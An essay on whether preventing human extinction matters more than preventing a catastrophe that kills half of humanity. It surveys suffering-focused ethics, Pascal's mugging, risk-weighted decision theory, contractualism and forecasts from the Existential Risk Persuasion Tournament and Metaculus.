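Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this suggests negative utilitarianism, which in its simplest form ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. Few philosophers now hold that view, but several defend or explore weaker versions of Popper's idea.

Roger Crisp's *Pessimism about the Future* imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Crisp argues that it is at least as reasonable to think this would be good overall as to think it would be bad or to have no opinion. His reason is that he finds it as reasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure, friendship, knowledge or beauty could make up for a single hour of torture by electric shock as to believe that some amount could. People who have never been tortured are also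 badly placed to judge, and even those who have suffered agony may be unable to remember how bad it was.

One difficulty for the view that pleasure can't outweigh agony is that pains form a scale. Many small steps lead from an hour with a sore hangnail to an hour of torture, and it seems odd that a slightly higher voltage could turn a pain that pleasure can outweigh into one that it can't. Crisp replies that agony has a quality that milder pain lacks, and that we can tell a smooth head is bald without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. The comparison explains why nobody can find the boundary, but not how crossing it could make an unlimited difference, since becoming bald makes no such difference to anything.

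Crisp also accepts that it may be just as reasonable to hold the opposite view, that some experiences are so good that no amount of suffering could outweigh them. In the shorter *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a similar priority from two premises that many people find plausible:

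- Some number of tortured lives, say 10 billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- However many happy people join the world, enough extra lives just short of being worth living would make the whole addition bad.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million of these slightly bad lives. Then 10 billion tortured lives would be no worse than a million times as many slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise about torture. The same argument works for any number, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Now suppose we add a vast population of blissful people to the world, along with enough slightly bad lives to make the addition bad overall. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life would make the addition even worse. So no amount of bliss can make up for one tortured life.

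The proof also assumes that we can rank any two populations, though Mogensen finds that dropping it does little to avoid the conclusion. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion and considers its apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. A critic could instead hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones outweighs them. This is probably the easiest way to avoid the conclusion, because few people have firm views about unlimited numbers of slightly bad lives.

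Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even without extreme suffering. His reason is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that the ideal population is zero. He adds that the last generation will suffer whenever it lives, so delaying extinction only adds the harms of the generations in between. By the same reasoning, a famine that killed half of humanity would be an additional harm, because a last generation would still have to suffer later.

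Many people accept a milder asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy person doesn't make it better. Critics have said that this favours extinction too, since any long future will include some miserable people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that it need not, with three small worlds in which the numbers are lifetime wellbeing:

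| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 3 is plausibly better than World 2, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If World 1 were better than World 3, it would also be better than World 2. But World 2 only adds two people with lives worth living to World 1, so under the asymmetry it is no worse than World 1. World 1 therefore isn't better than World 3, even though World 3 contains a life not worth living. By similar reasoning, happy lives don't establish that survival is better than extinction. Adding them can cancel out other benefits, so people who accept the asymmetry may also struggle to show that survival is better.

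### Counting later suffering

Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The famine calculation covers only the process. Being extinct would also prevent all the suffering of later generations, which may be far greater. If 8 billion people each spend 1% of their time in severe suffering, or three to four days a year, that adds up to 80 million years of suffering annually. At that rate, the total would match the famine's in about 113 years.

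Anyone who thinks this suffering outweighs everything good in the future will give *M* a negative value. If *M* is −10, for example, extinction causes 1 − 10 = −9 units of harm, which is a large net benefit despite the deaths. A half-population catastrophe with a 1% chance of no recovery still causes 0.4 units of expected harm. Someone with these values would want to prevent the smaller catastrophe but not extinction.

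Magnus Vinding points out in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* (Center for Reducing Suffering) that humanity might one day abolish suffering in every species that can feel. If that is likely enough, extinction could be terrible even for someone who cares only about suffering. The disagreement is then about what humanity will do with its future, and nobody has good evidence on that.

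### Animals

Crisp's asteroid would kill everything that can feel, but an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other species, because pathogens don't pass easily between distantly related animals.

Human extinction would, however, end farming. Mogensen cites an estimate of 20 billion chickens alive at any time. *The World Destruction Argument* (Simon Knutsson, 2017) reports scores from −10 to 10 that two specialists, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, gave the lives of American farm animals. Both scored caged hens very low, at −8 and −7, but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat, at 3 and −8. If the more pessimistic scores are right and a year of a chicken's life is as bad as one hundredth of a year of severe human suffering, 20 billion chickens would match the famine's total in 45 years. The one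 hundredth is only an assumption, but with this many animals, even a small weight for each one matters.

Human extinction would also leave wild animals with more room and nobody to help them. A cod can produce a million young, nearly all of which die before they can breed. If most of those short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a world without people could contain more suffering than the present one. Mogensen thinks such lives may be only slightly bad, since many animals may be barely conscious when they die. Whether they outweigh the best human lives then depends on whether enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. The claim that they can is one of the two premises of the argument about torture.

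A catastrophe that killed half the population would probably also reduce farming and increase wild land, but less than extinction would, and only until the human population recovered. For someone who wants less suffering, an extinction caused by AI might be worse than either. Knutsson notes that a system that replaced humanity might expand into space and create vastly more beings able to suffer. The effect of human extinction on animals and other minds therefore depends on its cause, and for most causes it is uncertain whether extinction would increase or reduce their suffering.

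### The objection from painless extinction

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone who went on living would suffer at least a little, so a theory that counts only suffering seems to imply that we should use the weapon. In the calculation above, painless extinction would score zero, which is better than either the famine or an ordinary week. Unless the weapon also killed animals, it might not reduce total suffering, but killing them too makes the conclusion worse. Surveys that compare painful with painless extinction can test how widely people share the objection to this conclusion.

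Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has a similar problem. If someone killed everyone in a paradise and replaced them with slightly happier beings, the total would rise, so traditional utilitarians would have to call the killing right. This is a good reply to traditional utilitarians who use Smart's objection, but other people can take both cases as evidence that a theory needs to count more than the total of happiness and suffering.

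A suffering-focused view could count the harm of death to the person who dies. On the most widely accepted account, death is bad for people because it deprives them of good years. Someone who gives good experiences no weight can't use that explanation. Vinding suggests instead that death, murder and violations of rights are bad in themselves, and perhaps as bad as extreme suffering. On that view, no amount of happiness would make up for torture, but killing everyone could still be worse than letting humanity continue. Vinding also observes that everyone dies eventually, so an earlier extinction would probably mean fewer deaths in total. The harm of death therefore counts against extinction only if it lies in dying early or being killed, and some people in future generations would also die early or be killed.

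Even a painless death can ruin people's plans. Parents want to see their children grow up, and many people work on things they hope will outlast them. Vinding argues that, on some views that measure wellbeing by whether people get what they want, an involuntary extinction could leave people worse off overall than survival would. An extinction that everyone chose, by not having children, would frustrate their desires much less. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) similarly revises negative utilitarianism to count the need for autonomy as well as the need not to suffer. When meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, Häyry calls for a fuller ethical analysis, so the theory no longer leads automatically to a duty to end sentient life.

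Limits on what people may do to one another rule out using Smart's weapon more directly. Mogensen stresses that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine how anyone should act. Benatar, who thinks extinction would be better, still objects to killing people to bring it about, for the usual moral reasons. People's lives may be worth continuing even if, in his view, they were not worth starting.

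But these limits apply mainly to causing extinction, and a funder's decision about whether to prevent it is more like deciding whether to deflect Crisp's asteroid. Crisp argues that someone who believes in strict moral duties could reasonably let the asteroid hit, because deflecting it would benefit some people but do terrible harm to others. Accepting every limit on killing therefore doesn't by itself give someone a reason to spend money on preventing extinction. The reason has to come from the harm of the deaths, the plans they would cut short or the good that later lives would contain.

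## Small probabilities and aversion to risk

The comparisons so far multiply the probability of each catastrophe by the harm it would do. This is the standard method, but some people distrust it when the probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. Others think decisions should give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes.

### Pascal's mugging

Petra Kosonen describes the best-known problem case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you give the promise any chance of being true, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the choice with the higher expected value. Nick Bostrom wrote a dialogue about this case. Critics say that appeals to prevent extinction work the same way.

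Nanda answers that a 1% chance of extinction is small but far larger than the odds in Pascal's mugging. The argument also doesn't require the full theory of expected value, since people who reject the theory still want bridges and planes to fail far less than 0.1% of the time.

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), Elliott Thornley objects that this reply uses the wrong probability. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but paying is still foolish because it is extremely unlikely to change how the coin lands. Someone choosing a career should likewise ask how likely their own work is to prevent extinction, and that chance is far below 1% even if the risk of extinction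 is 1%.

Thornley still thinks the chance is high enough, because readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is weak evidence, since a short chain of acquaintances gives readers little influence over the person at the end of it. Governments are in a different position, and Thornley accepts that if the risk is high, the United States or the world as a whole can probably reduce it.

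Nanda guesses that the effective altruism movement could cut the risk from AI by a tenth, which would lower a 1% risk to 0.9%. If 10,000 people did the work, each would on average reduce the risk by 1 in 10 million, saving 820 lives in expectation. If the same number of people cut a 10% risk of losing half of humanity by a tenth, each would on average reduce it by 1 in a million, saving 4,100 lives in expectation. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how people who each have a small chance of making a difference can have a substantial effect together.

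People often act on chances of roughly this size. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* repeats an example from Greaves and MacAskill, in which cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or seatbelt. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point about aviation. But a helmet costs little and a cyclist may wear it on thousands of rides, while a career is a large commitment that most people make only a few times. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* offers a closer comparison with voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but many people still think voting is worthwhile.

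One commenter on Nanda's post objected that work on climate change can make the outcome slightly better, but work on extinction matters only if it makes the difference between humanity dying out and surviving. Nanda replied that many ordinary efforts have thresholds too. A meat company may not respond when one customer stops buying chicken, but occasionally one lost sale triggers a large cut in production, so each customer still has a worthwhile effect on average. By the same reasoning, the average share of the 10,000 workers is 1 in 10 million wherever the threshold lies. Some of them will contribute much less than that, and some may increase the risk by mistake.

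The objection points to a real difference in what partial success against each catastrophe would achieve. Someone who improves vaccines or emergency food supplies might save millions of people even if a half-population catastrophe still happens. Partial success against extinction would mean leaving some survivors, which could be worth almost as much as full success to a longtermist but much less to someone who counts only deaths. A person who wants to be fairly confident of helping someone therefore has a reason to work on the smaller catastrophe.

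### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, propose ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in 1714. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of handling such outcomes has a serious drawback.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living another day.

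Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to either reject at least one of the swaps, however large its reward, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject such a swap timid and theories that accept the final gamble reckless.

Using a threshold is one way of being timid, but the results depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we divide a 1% chance of extinction into 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and a threshold of one in a million excludes them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that applies the threshold to the worst outcomes taken together, so the 1% counts in full. Even then, a project with slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of saving half of humanity would rank above one with slightly less than that chance of saving everyone,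 however valuable the future might be.

The result also depends on whether we count each worker's chances or the group's. If we ignore chances below 1 in 5 million, an individual worker's chance of preventing the half-population catastrophe counts, but their chance of preventing extinction does not. Together, the 10,000 workers have chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, both above the threshold. The joint figures seem to me the better guide, because it is hard to defend a rule under which every worker ignores a risk they could substantially reduce together.

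Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism. She also notes that people who ignore them are open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave them worse off. In this comparison, ignoring probabilities below a threshold could even strengthen the longtermist ranking. If *M* is 10,000 and the chance of no recovery is 1 in 10,000, the break-even ratio is about 6,700, but ignoring that chance raises it to about 20,000.

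Recklessness is also problematic because, with a few modest assumptions, it implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good. Hayden Wilkinson nevertheless defends a similar view, which he calls "fanaticism". Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that Wilkinson's argument is related to one by Beckstead and Thomas, who argue that timid people may have to judge which gambles are worth taking here by events in remote galaxies that they can't affect.

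People can compare a 1% risk with a 10% risk without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more in the earlier case, where a chance of extinction just above 1 in 2 million outweighs the certainty that half of humanity dies. Someone who rejects reckless trades has good reason to prevent the certain deaths instead.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

People can take every probability seriously and still be averse to risk. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from each new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

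Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. On her theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement, multiplied by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², Sheila's gamble is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, and she prefers the certain 49.

With the same squared function, and treating the two catastrophes as separate gambles, the illustrative risks change as follows:

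| | Extinction | Half-population catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding it | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of avoiding it, squared | 98.01% | 81% |
| Weight on the catastrophe | 1.99% | 19% |

Both weights nearly double, so the comparison hardly changes. At *M* = 0, the smaller catastrophe has 4.8 times as much weighted harm as extinction, down from 5. At *M* = 9 with certain recovery, extinction has 2.1 times as much as the smaller catastrophe, up from 2.

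Stronger risk aversion makes little difference. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) reports that Buchak thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. A function of the form *p<sup>n</sup>* fits this limit when *n* is about 2.6, and it gives extinction a weight of roughly 2.6% and the smaller catastrophe roughly 24%. At *M* = 0, the smaller catastrophe still carries more than four times the weighted harm. For small risks, raising the chance of safety to the power *n* multiplies every weight by roughly *n*, so their order stays much the same.

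Risk aversion slightly favours preventing extinction when a funder compares small reductions in each risk. Suppose the world faces a single gamble, with a 1% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of losing half the population and an 89% chance of neither. With the squared function and *M* = 0, reducing the chance of extinction is worth 2.1 times as much as reducing the chance of the smaller catastrophe by the same amount, compared with 2 times without risk aversion. At *M* = 9 with certain recovery, risk aversion raises the ratio from 20 to 22.

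The result is very different for people who are risk-averse about the good they personally do. Someone working to prevent extinction has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8.2 billion people. Squaring that chance reduces the value of their work from 820 lives to less than one ten-thousandth of a life. For someone working to prevent the smaller catastrophe, the value falls from 4,100 lives to about 0.004. The smaller catastrophe is now 50 times as good a cause, rather than 5 times, but saving a single life for certain is better than either. Such risk aversion is understandable in people who don't want to waste their careers, but it is a poor way to look after others, because all 10,000 workers could act on it and leave the risks as high as before.

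Ordinary risk aversion can also lead to poor combinations of choices. Suppose Sheila makes a second trip, on which the risky reserve has 100 new species if the first risky reserve had none, and none if the first had 100. If she plays safe on both trips, she sees 98 species, but if she takes both risks, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, Buchak's theory lets her plan for the second and take both risks. A funder with many projects can do the same by judging them together.

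### When the future might be terrible

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to argue that risk-averse people who care about the total balance of pleasure and pain should prefer to hasten human extinction. He presents this as a challenge to how longtermists reason. He starts from the fact that making a long future more likely also makes a long and miserable one more likely.

His example gives four possible futures these values, measured in years of extremely happy life:

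| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in a million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>13</sup> | nearly 99.9% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in a billion |

In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the happy future counts 1,000 times as much as the miserable one. With the squared function, the happy future's weight falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, while the miserable future's weight doubles to two in a billion, so the miserable future now counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one. Pettigrew finds that even somewhat milder risk aversion favours a donation that makes a painless extinction slightly more likely.

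If this is right, risk-averse people would not want to prevent extinction but would want to prevent a half-population catastrophe, which causes immediate harm and may leave a worse society behind. They would be in the same position as someone who gives *M* a negative value because of future suffering.

Pettigrew's conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities. His long happy future has only a one-in-a-million chance, and his donation lowers the probability of the happy and miserable futures by the same amount, although the happy one is 1,000 times as likely. Suppose instead that the happy future has a 10% chance and the donation reduces the chance of each future by the same proportion. The squared weight on the happy future is then 1%, five million times the weight on the miserable one, and the risk-averse donor wants humanity to survive. One could also give extra value to the art and science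 of a good future, an option Pettigrew considers but finds rather ad hoc.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that even people who fear a miserable future above all have better options than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of a miserable future, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Humanity is also very unlikely to agree to die out peacefully, and violent attempts to end it could make a miserable future more likely. This reply seems decisive against acting on Pettigrew's conclusion, though it leaves open how much to spend on preventing extinction.

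Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight up a dangerous mountain. Five would go on, but three would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. More generally, he thinks people who might harm others should give extra weight to the most risk-averse of those affected. Since many future people will probably be risk-averse, everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf.

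Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. They also point out that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who will have a risky life and grow up cautious, or have a different child later, who will have a safe life and grow up bold. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

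Mogensen raises a different problem. Two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. If both use the squared function, each values the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total wellbeing from 10 to 11, so someone who applies risk aversion only to the total has to choose it against both people's wishes. Pettigrew's calculation also applies risk aversion to the total, so respect for individual attitudes to risk can't justify it.

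Buchak applies the same theory to a different question and uses it to support preventing extinction. According to Pettigrew, she argues that we should spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on improving people's health today, but should improve their health rather than raise the chance of a wonderful future. Risk aversion can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether extinction ranks near the bottom of the possible outcomes or well above the bottom.

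### Comparing individual claims

Contractualists avoid adding up harms across people. In one common form of the view, they compare the strongest objections that any individual could reasonably raise to each policy. If we judge those objections by each person's risk of death beforehand, we compare a risk of *p<sub>E</sub>* from extinction with a risk of *p<sub>H</sub>*/2 from a catastrophe that kills half of humanity at random.

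With the illustrative figures, each person faces a 1% risk from extinction and a 5% risk from the smaller catastrophe, so each has a stronger claim to protection from the smaller catastrophe. The two claims are equal when the smaller catastrophe is twice as likely as extinction, which is also the break-even ratio at *M* = 0. The number of victims gives extinction no extra weight, and people who never come to exist have no complaint.

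The catastrophe would probably put some people at greater risk than others. If people in one country had a 90% chance of dying when it struck, their overall risk of dying in it would be 9%, and their claim to help would be nine times as strong as anyone's claim to protection from extinction. Survivors' hunger and grief would further strengthen claims to protection from the smaller catastrophe.

Contractualists of this kind may not give priority to either risk. A project that lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million saves 820 lives in expectation, but each person gains very little. A patient with a 50% chance of dying from a treatable disease has a far stronger claim to help. The strict version of the view also treats a 1% risk of death to one person as no less serious than the same risk to all 8.2 billion people. Many people will reasonably take that as evidence that the number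 of people at risk should matter.

### Aversion to poorly known probabilities

People often dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single estimate of the mixture can explain this, because if the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below 50%, the chance of drawing black must be above 50%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and they disagree about whether it is rational.

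One cautious rule is to judge each option by the highest probability that seems credible for the catastrophe it would prevent. Suppose the chance of extinction is between 0.1% and 10%, with a best guess of 1%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills half the population is between 5% and 15%, with a best guess of 10%. At *M* = 0, the best guesses make the smaller catastrophe five times as bad in expectation. The highest credible figures reverse the ranking, because a 10% chance of losing everyone causes more expected deaths than a 15% chance of losing half.

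The same caution can count against paying to prevent extinction. If a project might lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or might do nothing, its worst credible benefit is zero. A funder who judges projects by their worst credible benefit would instead choose one with a small but reliable effect on the smaller catastrophe. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours preventing extinction only when the uncertainty is mostly about the size of the risk and someone knows how to reduce that risk.

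## Forecasts of extinction and of smaller catastrophes

The examples so far used invented probabilities of 1% for extinction and 10% for a half-population catastrophe. Forecasters have estimated the probabilities of both extinction and smaller catastrophes for several hazards, but the best-known forecasts of smaller catastrophes cover events that kill at least 10% of people, or at least 1 billion. Many such events would kill far fewer than half. The ratio of these forecasts to forecasts of extinction is therefore roughly an upper limit on how many times likelier a half-population catastrophe is than extinction.

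### Early estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the guesses of people who attended a conference on these risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median guesses for the period before 2100 were 10% for an engineered pandemic that killed at least 1 billion people and 2% for one that caused extinction. For natural pandemics, the medians were 5% and 0.05%, a much larger ratio. Both medians were 5% for superintelligent AI, which suggests that many respondents expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

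In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. He explained the nuclear figure in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. His estimates imply a 4.9% chance of a full-scale nuclear war that does not end humanity's potential, 49 times the chance of one that does.

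Ord kept his estimate as low as 2% because the scientists now working on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, don't suggest that it would kill everyone. He found it hard to explain why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, which has fisheries and isn't a major target. Much of his remaining worry was about effects that nobody has thought of, since nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

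Ord's AI figure combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He gives no equivalent figure for AI disasters that kill many people but leave the future intact. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". In the interview, he said a 2% estimate for AI would not be very different from his own.

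### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers would be known within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. From June to October, participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, wrote up their reasons, debated and revised their forecasts.

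Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, they rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. They call the second method reciprocal scoring. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of everyone.

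According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Results for individual hazards come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and a post on AI by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The table compares their figures with the older ones. The ratio is the chance of the smaller catastrophe minus the chance of extinction, divided by the chance of extinction.

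| Hazard | Forecasters and date | Period | Smaller catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Oxford conference, 2008 | to 2100 | 10% (1 billion dead) | 1% | 9 |
| | Ord, 2020 | 100 years | 5% (full-scale war) | 0.1% (existential catastrophe) | 49 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | to 2100 | 4% (over 10% dead) | 0.074% | 53 |
| | Nuclear experts, 2022 | to 2100 | 8% (over 10% dead) | 0.55% | 14 |
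| Engineered pandemic | Oxford conference, 2008 | to 2100 | 10% (1 billion dead) | 2% | 4 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | to 2100 | 0.8% (over 10% dead) | 0.01% | 79 |
| | Biorisk experts, 2022 | to 2100 | 3% (over 10% dead) | 1% | 2 |
| Natural pandemic | Oxford conference, 2008 | to 2100 | 5% (1 billion dead) | 0.05% | 99 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | to 2100 | 1% (over 10% dead) | 0.0018% | 555 |
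| | Biorisk experts, 2022 | to 2100 | 0.85% (over 10% dead) | 0.01% | 84 |
| AI | Oxford conference, 2008 | to 2100 | 5% (1 billion dead) | 5% | 0 |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | to 2100 | 2.13% (over 10% dead) | 0.38% | 4.6 |
| | AI experts, 2022 | to 2100 | 12% (over 10% dead) | 3% | 3 |

These ratios compare medians, so they may not match what any single forecaster believed. Even so, the superforecasters' ratio for AI is less than a tenth of their ratio for any other hazard. The pattern is less clear among experts, because the biorisk experts' ratio for engineered pandemics is lower still. But only seven of them answered that question. The organisers asked it in separate surveys and kept it out of the main debate because they feared that written arguments would give someone ideas for causing such a pandemic.

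At *M* = 9 with certain recovery, the break-even ratio is 20. The superforecasters' upper limit on the ratio for AI is 4.6, far below 20, so extinction causes more expected harm than smaller catastrophes. Their upper limit for nuclear war is 53, but nobody knows what share of those smaller catastrophes would kill about half of humanity, so it's unclear which causes more expected harm.

If only deaths count, whether extinction or smaller catastrophes from AI matter more depends on how deadly the smaller ones are. On the superforecasters' figures, they cause as many expected deaths as extinction if they kill an average of 22% of people, compared with 33% on the AI experts' figures. Smaller nuclear catastrophes cause more expected deaths than extinction from nuclear war on either group's figures, even if each kills only a tenth of humanity.

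### Why the debate changed few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had money at stake and four months to argue. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled hastily written notes, replies that often took more than a week, and a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

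Forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so their disagreement may come more from general outlook than from what they knew about any one technology. Those most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so events over the next few years may not show who was right.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the AI figures were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, which raises the ratio of catastrophe to extinction risk from 4.6 to about 20. That would remove most of the contrast between AI and the other hazards. But as Hadshar notes, superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group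 who have often discussed forecasts together. Being good at this task may have little to do with forecasting catastrophe or extinction accurately.

### Newer forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions that separate catastrophes from near-extinctions. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked about a fall of that size within a five-year period, and by August 2025 forecasters put the chance at 35%. Other questions in the site's *Ragnarök Question Series* cover what would cause such a catastrophe and whether each kind would kill at least 95% of people.

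| Hazard | Chance that it is the cause, if a catastrophe occurs | Chance that a catastrophe of this kind kills 95% or more | Ratio of smaller catastrophes to near-extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Metaculus, October 2024: 26% | Metaculus, October 2025: 5% | 19 |
| Pathogens | Shulman and Thornley, citing Metaculus in 2025: 23% (engineered only) | Metaculus, October 2025: 8% | about 12 |
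| AI | Metaculus, June 2026: 25% | Metaculus, September 2025: 30% | about 2 |

A near-extinction in this sense could leave 410 million people alive, so the ratios to actual extinction must be higher. AI again has the lowest ratio by a wide margin. Multiplying by the overall 35% gives each hazard a roughly 8–9% chance of causing a catastrophe, although the forecasts were made in different months.

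The tournament's experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants also pointed out that such a war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands.

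Forecasts of full-scale nuclear war probably come closest to forecasts of a catastrophe that kills half the population. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that the famine after such a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects less severe effects, but he and Thornley still put the expected deaths in the billions. They estimate the chance of such a war at around 3%, near Ord's 5%. Rodriguez averaged other people's forecasts and got 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between the two countries, or about 32% over a century if the risk stays constant.

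The 2025 Metaculus forecast of an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 is harder to use. Two countries could meet its definition by each detonating 50 fairly small weapons abroad, which might kill far less than half of humanity.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord later judged that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was close to expiring, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed. He still knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could kill everyone, but he expected those arsenals to grow. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks Ord's figure for extinction is too high, but adds that an all-out war would make a country much more likely to release a hidden stock of biological weapons. If so, some of the extinction risk from nuclear war would come from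 engineered disease.

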